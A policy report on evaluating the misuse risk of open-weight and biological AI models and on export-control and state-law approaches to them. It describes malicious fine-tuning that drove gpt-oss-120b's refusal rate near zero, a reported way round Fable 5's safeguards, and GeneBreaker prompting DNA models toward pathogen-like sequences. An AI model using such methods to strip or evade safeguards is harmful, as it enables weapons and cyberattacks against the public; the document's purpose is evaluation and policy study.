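A list of fields is the easiest criterion to apply, since the developer's documentation usually shows whether a model is covered, but it includes the many harmless protein tools along with the few worrying ones. A described capability is more selective. Meta's cyber threshold, for example, refers to work that would take expert teams a month or more. Such a description does not depend on any particular test, so it lasts longer than a score, but two assessors can interpret it differently.

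A test score leaves less room for argument, but a task can't show whether a newer model is better once existing models get perfect scores on it. On ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues' test of practical biology skills, three of the eight models they ran got a perfect score in every run on one of the tasks.

The misuse argument is about whether a model supplies something the attacker lacks. Measured help comes closest to measuring this, but it is slow and expensive to establish. The public cares most about the size of harm, but nobody can observe it in advance. An assessor has to multiply estimates such as the chance that someone tries, that the model gets them a working design, that they manage to make it, and that it spreads. If each of those four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 (3⁴).

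Developers often state a criterion in one form and test it in another. OpenAI counts a model as "High" risk in biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond the help they could get without the model. This criterion concerns how much the model helps people, but the company's evidence consists largely of test scores.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

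OpenAI had to decide whether gpt-oss-120b met the "High" criterion before it published the weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, describe the testing in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of other open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify before using. They therefore modified the model themselves as an attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

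Their imagined attacker has strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers it is rewarded for. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

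Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with the leading open-weight models of the time and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High".

| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
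| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | Worse | Clearly better |

(The 1.2-point deficit that Zhang reports on practical know-how may refer to the version without the extra training.)

The released model scored zero on the written-answer test because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it did better than the human experts. The fourth step of an assessment matters because testing only the released version would have missed this ability.

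The hacking version barely improved. Without hints, it scored 0% on simulated computer networks, as did o3. On professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

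OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity even after further training. OpenAI then published the weights.

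The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training to gpt-oss but not to its rivals. This makes the rivals look weaker and overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do. They were less cautious in estimating the most that gpt-oss could do. Their specialised datasets were fairly small and their tools basic, and they accept that a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

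### What the outside reviewers could not check

Before finishing the study, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method, including METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, such as showing how the model's refusals changed after the extra training. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of the six urgent recommendations.

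Sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model is "High", and OpenAI replied that it made a "holistic" judgement. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. Registering a threshold privately may stop a company from moving it after seeing the results, but outsiders can't confirm whether the company kept to it. METR suggested a workable compromise, in which companies that need to revise their thresholds share the revisions with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

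This gap weakens the comparison with o3. Much of the case for release rested on gpt-oss being no better than o3, which OpenAI had classified as below "High". That argument holds only if the classification was correct. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test of finding errors in published procedures, so that test was unusually important. An early version of it had overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

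METR's scope was also narrow. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. The review also did not cover an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result, which others could then build on.

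The study was still far more thorough than a count of refusals, and it supports the decision OpenAI made in 2025. But it is a poor guide to what open models can do now. Kimi K2.5, released five months after gpt-oss-120b, scored seven points higher on Epoch AI's index. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, were among the agents that beat the median expert on ABC-Bench. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated network attack, a kind of test on which gpt-oss scored 0% without hints. These tests differ from OpenAI's, so they don't measure progress exactly, but the results make it much harder to assume that current open models are "below High".

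Showing that the best closed models are safe has also become harder. Zhang quotes Anthropic, which admitted in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

### Measuring help to beginners

OpenAI's definition of "High" is about beginners, but none took part in the gpt-oss study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners directly in a randomised trial and found no significant benefit from chatbots in the laboratory. Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,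 with the safety classifiers switched off.

The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff set them goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them. The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus, and the main outcome was whether a participant finished the three central ones. The people judging the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

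Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. On growing cells, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Both groups still rated YouTube more useful than any single chatbot.

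With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to succeed. Suppose chatbots had truly doubled the odds of finishing:

Odds with the internet alone: 5 ÷ 71 ≈ 0.070

Doubled odds: 0.141

Chance of finishing: 0.141 ÷ 1.141 ≈ 12%

Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

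The trial is good evidence against the most extreme fear about mid-2025 chatbots, that they could quickly turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it cannot show that a model is safe to release. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and better tools could help more. Many participants made limited use of the chatbots, and 40% never uploaded an image. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The trial included no experts, and no participant used a protein or genome model.

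Such trials are also slow. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. A company that wanted this kind of evidence about its own model would have to delay the release by months, and a trial large enough to have adequate statistical power would take longer or cost more.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, report that three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology procedure. They argue that assessors overrate tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing, as a barrier to misuse, and they cite a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemistry to make an explosive. If they are right, even Llama 3.1 405B is a serious misuse hazard, and a release test that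 treated tacit knowledge as a barrier would have wrongly passed it.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence concerns the quality of the advice, though, while Hong and colleagues measured what people did with it. Participants in the trial had newer models than Brent and McKelvey tested, and few finished. In the task that required the most knowledge, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not always tell. So accurate answers to an expert's questions are not enough to show that a novice would succeed. But the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so it can't settle the argument in favor of Hong and colleagues either.

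### Why narrow models are harder to test

Most of these methods assume a model that answers questions. Much of the standard procedure fails on biological design tools, which Zakaria calls "a different threat surface" from language models.

A protein or genome model takes in a sequence or structure and returns another, so an assessor cannot measure how often it refuses harmful requests, and there is no refusal training for an attacker to remove. The user's intent is often unclear from the request too, since someone who wants to know which mutations help a virus escape immunity might be designing a vaccine or a weapon. The fourth step is then mainly to ask how much better the model would become if someone trained it further on specialised data or connected it to a capable AI agent.

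The results of biological models are also harder to judge. An expert or a computer program can mark a chatbot's answer in minutes, but a designed protein or genome often has to be tested in a laboratory to find out whether it works, as the AI-written phages were. Human experts are a poor benchmark, since no biologist writes whole genomes unaided. It is better to compare the model with older software, a comparison the reviewer of the phage preprint had found missing.

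The most serious difficulty is that a successful test may itself produce hazardous information. Liu and colleagues mention GeneBreaker, in which a language model tries to get DNA models to produce sequences resembling those of pathogens. The same test on a more capable model might produce a sequence that nobody should have. Liu and colleagues' principles for biosecurity tests require assessors to keep hazardous information to a minimum while measuring dangerous abilities, and to prefer automatic scoring.

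Evaluators often get around this by testing a model on a harmless stand-in, as Wallace and colleagues did for most of their biology tests. For a chatbot, the stand-in can be very similar to the real task, because troubleshooting a harmless experiment takes much the same skill as troubleshooting a dangerous one. For a genome model, it can be much less similar, as when phages stand in for viruses that infect people.

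Testing fewer tools also helps. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on tools that materially contribute to biological design or engineering, and mostly sets aside those used for harmless classification, interpretation and quality control.

RAND plans to score tools as it did for the Global Risk Index, but more often. Its planned Observatory would rate tools from their technical descriptions, so nobody would have to generate a dangerous design. This approach is cheap enough to cover hundreds of tools, unlike laboratory testing. But the descriptions contain only what developers have noticed and chosen to write down. A model with an ability its developers never looked for would probably get a reassuring score, so a low rating is weaker evidence than a high one.

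The four factors that Tse and colleagues use for general-purpose models (abilities, users, setting and society's resilience) also suit narrow models well. For a hypothetical model that designs viral proteins, an assessor would test its abilities in combination with the best available AI agent. Trained laboratories would be a greater concern than beginners, because the work that follows the design takes skill. The setting could be almost anywhere, since many such models run on a single graphics processor. Resilience would depend partly on whether companies that make DNA check what customers order, a measure that Tse and colleagues mention.

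On their account, the same model could exceed the threshold in a society with weak checks but not in one with strong checks. That is reasonable for a product sold country by country, but anyone in the world can download an open-weight model. The assessor would therefore have to assume the weakest checks an attacker could reach, which for DNA orders might be those of a careless supplier abroad.

Tse and colleagues would then place the model in one of three zones. A green-zone model can be released openly, a yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model stays unpublished until the developer has re-evaluated it. Before release, their method handles the fourth and fifth steps well because it requires tests of deliberately altered models and comparisons with existing tools. They also advise a lower threshold for an open model than for a hosted one with the same abilities.

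The method is weakest at its sixth step, where Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four factors but give no numbers for combining them. Two careful assessors could put the same protein model in different zones, and a developer who disagreed would have no fixed threshold to cite. METR had much the same problem with OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds.

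## What do export control lists show about listing dangerous models?

For decades, governments have published export control lists that set technical thresholds for dangerous goods. A company that makes lasers can compare its product with the relevant entry to see whether it needs an export licence, whereas OpenAI's outside reviewers never learned the company's threshold for biology. Some governments have now tried to list software and AI models in the same way. Their lists have done little to limit open release, mostly because the rules exempt anything that is already public.

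### How dual-use control works

Dual-use items have ordinary civilian uses but can also help a foreign army or a weapons programme. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls them through the Export Administration Regulations. Each entry on the BIS list has a code and a technical description. BIS gave AI model weights the code 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology. Exporters usually classify their own products, then check whether the entry requires a licence for the destination country. The same item may need a licence for China but not for Canada.

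Many entries on export control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on a common list. A common list makes it harder for a buyer refused in one country to buy from another, but every member has to consent before an entry changes.

No list can name every item that could be misused, so end-use controls cover unlisted items. A laboratory freezer needs no licence for most buyers, but it does if the exporter knows the buyer will use it to make biological weapons. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS can send these "is informed" letters confidentially.

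These controls generally don't apply to published software or technology, even when it matches a list entry exactly. Software or technology counts as published once it is available to the public with no limits on passing it on, and putting a file on a public website is enough. A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download therefore puts them outside BIS's control.

### Encryption

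Encryption software is the main exception. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, when President Clinton moved civilian products to the Commerce Department's list. The controls depended mainly on key length, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992, companies could export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but not products that were much stronger.

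40-bit key: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² possible keys

56-bit key: 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, or 65,536 times as many

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit encryption key in 56 hours. The main US export control entry for encryption still uses 56 bits as its threshold. Ordinary phones and web browsers now use keys of 128 bits or more, so BIS has kept the rule workable by adding exceptions for mass-market products instead of raising the threshold.

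Unlike other software, encryption source code stayed under export control even after its author had published it. In 1994 the State Department allowed a printed cryptography textbook to be exported but required a licence to export a disk containing the source code printed in the book. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over the requirement that he get a licence to publish an encryption program he had written.

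In January 2000 the government largely stopped controlling the publication of encryption source code. Anyone could post it online without a licence if they notified the government of the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped the notification requirement, except for code that uses non-standard cryptography.

Encryption controls show that a government can exclude a named kind of software from the exemption for published material. They also show that such a restriction is hard to maintain once equivalent software is available abroad and banks and online shops need it. A narrow biological model has far fewer users, so there would be much less commercial pressure to lift a control. The case for control may also be stronger, because encryption mostly protects its users. But foreign laboratories can publish their own models, just as foreign programmers published their own encryption.

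### Software that analyses satellite images

In January 2020 BIS listed a narrow AI tool by its function. The entry covered software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse satellite images and similar data automatically. To fall under it, the software had to do four things:

- let the user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface;
- adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
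- train a network to detect the object from them;
- use the trained network to find the object in new images.

The entry set no minimum size and did not mention training compute, so it applied equally to a tool written on a laptop and one from a large defence contractor. Exporting either to any country except Canada required a licence.

The entry is close to how a regulator might list a hazardous protein or genome model. A developer could tell from its own documentation whether its software had the four features, but it could also avoid the control by leaving one out, for example by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands. A general model that can pick out vehicles in a photograph would probably fall outside the entry too, because nobody designed it specially for that task. The entry also didn't take into account how much harm a tool could do, so it treated software for counting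 cars outside shopping centres the same as software for finding missile launchers.

BIS placed the entry in 0Y521, a temporary category that lets it control an item at once while it seeks agreement from other countries. An item leaves the category after a year unless BIS extends the listing, as it did here in 2021 and 2022. The category would be useful for AI models because it is quick, but under the usual exemption, anyone who published such a tool openly did not need a licence.

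### Closed weights above 10²⁶ FLOP

The first US export control entry for AI model weights, 4E091, was based on the amount of computation used in training. The Biden administration created it in January 2025, in its last days, through the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces the figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order and notes that California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, uses it too.

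The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS said that no published model had reached the threshold and that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks at the time. Andrew Reddie, a researcher at Berkeley, writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that open weights were exempted because nobody can contain them after publication. BIS also meant to exempt any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so each strong open release would have freed some closed models from control as well.

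Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single vetted hospital in Brazil, but not to post them online for the whole world. That may be a sensible way to protect American companies' technology from theft or diversion, but it is a backwards way to prevent misuse, because a vetted hospital is a safer recipient than the general public.

The rule never restrained anyone, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled innovation. The entry's formal status is less clear. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Mayer Brown, describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, and Reddie wrote in June 2026 that BIS was "currently" not enforcing 4E091.

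### The letters to Anthropic

The Commerce Department had no working export control entry for AI models, so on 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Reddie, Amazon had told officials that a researcher had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

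Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter allowed listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

Commerce's legal reasoning was new in two ways. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had previously not treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated sending a prompt and receiving an answer as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let it control such access. One of the provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence in named countries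 such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

The government's best argument is probably distillation, since enough answers from a model can help train a rival. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing this to giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, which the rules do not treat as an export even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

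Officials feared that the models would help with hacking, but the letter only named two models and contained no test of hazard. A competitor with an equally capable model had no new duty and could not tell whether its next release would prompt a letter. Anthropic said that the reported weakness also affected models that had been on the market for months, which suggests that the line was arbitrary. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them in the 0Y521 category.

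The letter took effect at once only because Anthropic hosted the models. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn them, and the regulations would no longer have covered them. A letter could in principle apply to an open-weight developer before release, since giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. But BIS would have to know about the model in time, which is much less likely for a small university group than for Anthropic.

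### China's draft catalogue

China's proposal matters more for open release, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), lists 23 in AI, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

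For large models, the draft would require a licence to export "core technology", including weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets one of three tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of ability or use.

Reports differ on whether a model must meet more than one condition. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the draft covers models trained on "important data" *and* containing at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the top ten. The notice's thresholds are in an annex, and specialists who have analysed the detailed list disagree with the newspaper. The American law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), joins the size and ranking tests with "or" and lists models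 trained on important data separately. ChinaTalk also says any one of the three tests is enough.

The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N) gives the best evidence that important data is a separate ground for control. It explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that a model falls outside the important-data entry if the data is lawfully available to the public, or if such data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the model meets several other conditions, including not reproducing the data. JT&N adds that a model exempted on these grounds may still fall under the core-technology entry. That would be impossible if a model had to involve both important data and core technology to be controlled.

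A model with 2 trillion parameters needs a licence whatever its training data, and a small model trained on important data may need one too. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. This second test depends on the source of a model's training data, which can't be inferred from the model's breadth or size. It might cover a small biological model trained on sensitive health records, although it seems intended to protect the data. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class, and offered as services could not be exported at all.

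The three tests give very different results. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model has reached the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and that the largest training runs used about a fifth of that, 2 × 10²⁵. Four Chinese models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, have at least 2 trillion parameters. The parameter test suits Chinese developers' designs better, because many of their models use only a small part of the network on each token, which keeps training compute low. But developers choose the number of parameters, so they could keep a model just below the threshold.

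The ranking test is the vaguest. A model meets it by ranking in the top ten for overall performance, specialised ability, number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency or other measures, but the test does not specify who does the ranking. A model could therefore need an export licence because it is unusually safe. A rule against misuse would be unlikely to include a safety ranking, which suggests that the entry is meant largely to keep leading technology in China. ChinaTalk also describes the frontier-model controls as mainly protecting intellectual property.

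Other entries in the draft describe hazards. According to Akin, one bans the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and evading detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another requires a licence for AI that finds software vulnerabilities. In biomedicine, the draft bans the export of certain techniques for modifying pathogens. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exclusions for drug products and technology platforms do not apply to that ban. The pathogen entry concerns laboratory techniques, and it is unclear whether it would cover a genome model that helped with them.

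The draft places few restrictions on open-source technology. AI technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, would be outside the catalogue. New open-source AI releases would qualify for an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says would let developers export almost as soon as they declare. MOFCOM explained this in answers to the press, which the Chinese news site IT之家 republished as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Foreign customers could also use a restricted model through an API without a licence, which is the opposite of the US letter's approach. Running the model on infrastructure abroad would need a licence.

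Akin describes the automatic licence as available for restricted technologies but not prohibited ones. If the final rules keep that distinction, a developer could publish a 3-trillion-parameter model after filing a form, but could not lawfully export a new tool for generating malicious code by publishing it. The hazard entries would then limit open release much more than the size entries.

The comment period closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a Korean law firm's note posted on 1 December, said the final scope was undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the additions as proposed. Exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The registration form asks about exports made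 without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. ChinaTalk also notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because anything already public would be exempt.

### Describing size and describing hazard

The controls differ in what they measure and in what happens to published versions.

| Control | What brings an item under it | Kind of test | Published versions |
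|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption entry | Key longer than 56 bits | Function and strength | Notification only from 2000, mostly dropped in 2021 |
| US satellite-image entry (2020) | Four features of the software | Function | Exempt |
| US model-weight entry (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Size | Exempt |
| US letters to Anthropic (2026) | The models' names | None stated | None existed |
| China's draft, large models | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank | Size or rank | Exempt if already public, otherwise an automatic licence |
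| China's draft, malicious code | Ability to attack critical systems | Hazard | Exempt if already public, but apparently no automatic licence |

Only the last of these entries tests directly for serious harm. The encryption and satellite-image entries list a function on the assumption that it is sensitive enough to control. Listing by function is cruder than testing for hazard, but it covers narrow tools, which the size entries mostly miss. For example, the largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, one-fiftieth of China's proposed threshold.

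Size tests can also miss hazardous general models. According to ChinaTalk, no model from Z.AI has more than 2 trillion parameters, yet Epoch AI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. The ranking test or the vulnerability entry might cover GLM-5.3, but the size test would not.

Numerical thresholds have become outdated quickly. The 56-bit threshold went from marking strong encryption to marking weak encryption within a few years. China's 2-trillion-parameter threshold already covered four models on the day MOFCOM proposed it, and Alibaba had announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The 10²⁶ compute threshold looks more durable because no Chinese developer has reached it, but that partly reflects China's shortage of chips, and developers keep getting more ability from less compute. MOFCOM promises to remove outdated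 technologies from the catalogue, which would help with entries that have become too broad but not with new models that are small and dangerous.

Entries that describe a technology's function last longer. In 2020, while the United States was pressing for TikTok's sale, China restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations and for AI interfaces. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* reports that both entries were still in the catalogue that took effect in July 2025. But a description can come to cover too much. "AI interface technology" was a fairly specialised field in 2020, and the term could now describe part of almost any consumer app.

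### Why exempting published material weakens control

Exempting what is already public is sensible, because a licence cannot bring back a file that thousands of people have copied. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), the lawyer Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The only chokepoint for the release itself is before publication.

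The US exemption for published material also covers the act of publishing, so a model that matches a hazard entry exactly can still go online without anyone reviewing it. Because universities build most biological AI models and routinely publish them, a new BIS entry for hazardous genome models would have little effect on the tools that cause most concern. It would mainly affect companies that keep their models private.

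A legislator could require a licence for a model's first publication and exempt the model afterwards. China's draft takes this approach, although its licence is automatic, which makes the requirement much weaker. US encryption rules in the 1990s also required a licence before anyone posted code online, but they kept the code under control afterwards. A licensing requirement would have to be narrow to be tolerable, because if it covered all AI software, researchers would need official approval to publish their papers. A requirement limited to a short list of functions, such as designing viruses that infect people, would affect few researchers.

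### Does the First Amendment protect weights?

Any licence for publication raises the question of free speech in the United States, where courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In Bernstein's case, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, partly because it gave officials too much discretion and provided too little court review of their decisions. The appeal court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeal court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

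One argument is that if source code is speech, model weights are too, because they are files of symbols that researchers publish alongside their papers and other researchers study. The gene-finding features inside Evo 2 suggest that weights convey information to people who know how to analyze them.

The reply is that programmers write source code for other people to read, whereas a training algorithm sets billions of weights that nobody reads line by line. Publishing weights is more like handing out a machine than explaining how one works. Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes restrict what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed.

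That reasoning seems to favour a hazard-based rule, which restricts a model because of what it can help someone do. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP applies regardless of subject matter, which helps it in court, but it would restrict many harmless models and so would look badly matched to its purpose. A hazard-based rule would be better matched, although one written so loosely that it covered all AI models of biology might look like a restriction on a subject. No American court has settled whether model weights are speech.

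Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme without waiting to learn whether the First Amendment requires them. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It held that the censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and go to court to uphold a ban. For AI models, that would mean published criteria, a short deadline and a judge who could overrule the regulator. A list entry with stated parameters could meet these conditions, but a confidential letter that names two models and gives no standard would be unlikely to.

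## How do rules combine a compute threshold with a test for catastrophic harm?

Laws written for advanced AI usually use training compute to decide which developers have duties, and a definition of large-scale harm to decide what those developers must look for. California and the European Union have laws of this kind in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most export control entries apply only one kind of test, such as key length or a list of software features.

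A two-stage rule works roughly like this:

1. The developer adds up the compute it used to train a model and compares the total with a figure in the law.
2. If the total is below the figure, the developer has no further duties under the rule.
3. If the total is above it, the developer assesses whether the model could contribute to the kind of disaster the law defines.
4. The developer publishes or reports the results and takes whatever precautions the law requires.

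A compute threshold spares most developers the expense of testing for catastrophic harm, which is why Heim and Koessler recommended compute as a first filter. But nobody has to run the harm test on a model that falls below the threshold, so a mistake at the compute stage is never corrected.

### The 2023 order and its threshold for biology

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 partly addressed this problem by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. The threshold was 10²³ operations for these models, a thousand times lower than the 10²⁶ for models in general (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023).

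The order included its harm test in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It did not specify a number of deaths. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible for open weights.

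The same definition also required training on broad data and usefulness in a wide range of contexts, which would probably exclude a model of DNA. The drafters got around this by applying the reporting duty to any model above either compute threshold until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed conditions. The biological threshold could therefore cover narrow models too.

A developer training a model above either figure had to tell the government about its training plans, how it was protecting the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. It did not need permission to publish the model. The order called for a study of open weights, and the Commerce Department's 2024 report advised the government to monitor open models for danger rather than restrict them.

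President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 the following month.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, which Heim and Koessler had recommended leaving out. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The question of whether a model is dangerous therefore arises only if it is both large and general.

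"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
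- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers both misuse and loss of control. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a marginal-risk test whose baseline leaves out other foundation models, so a developer can cite a textbook that contains the same information but not a rival's chatbot. That avoids the problem of successive releases each looking harmless compared with the last.

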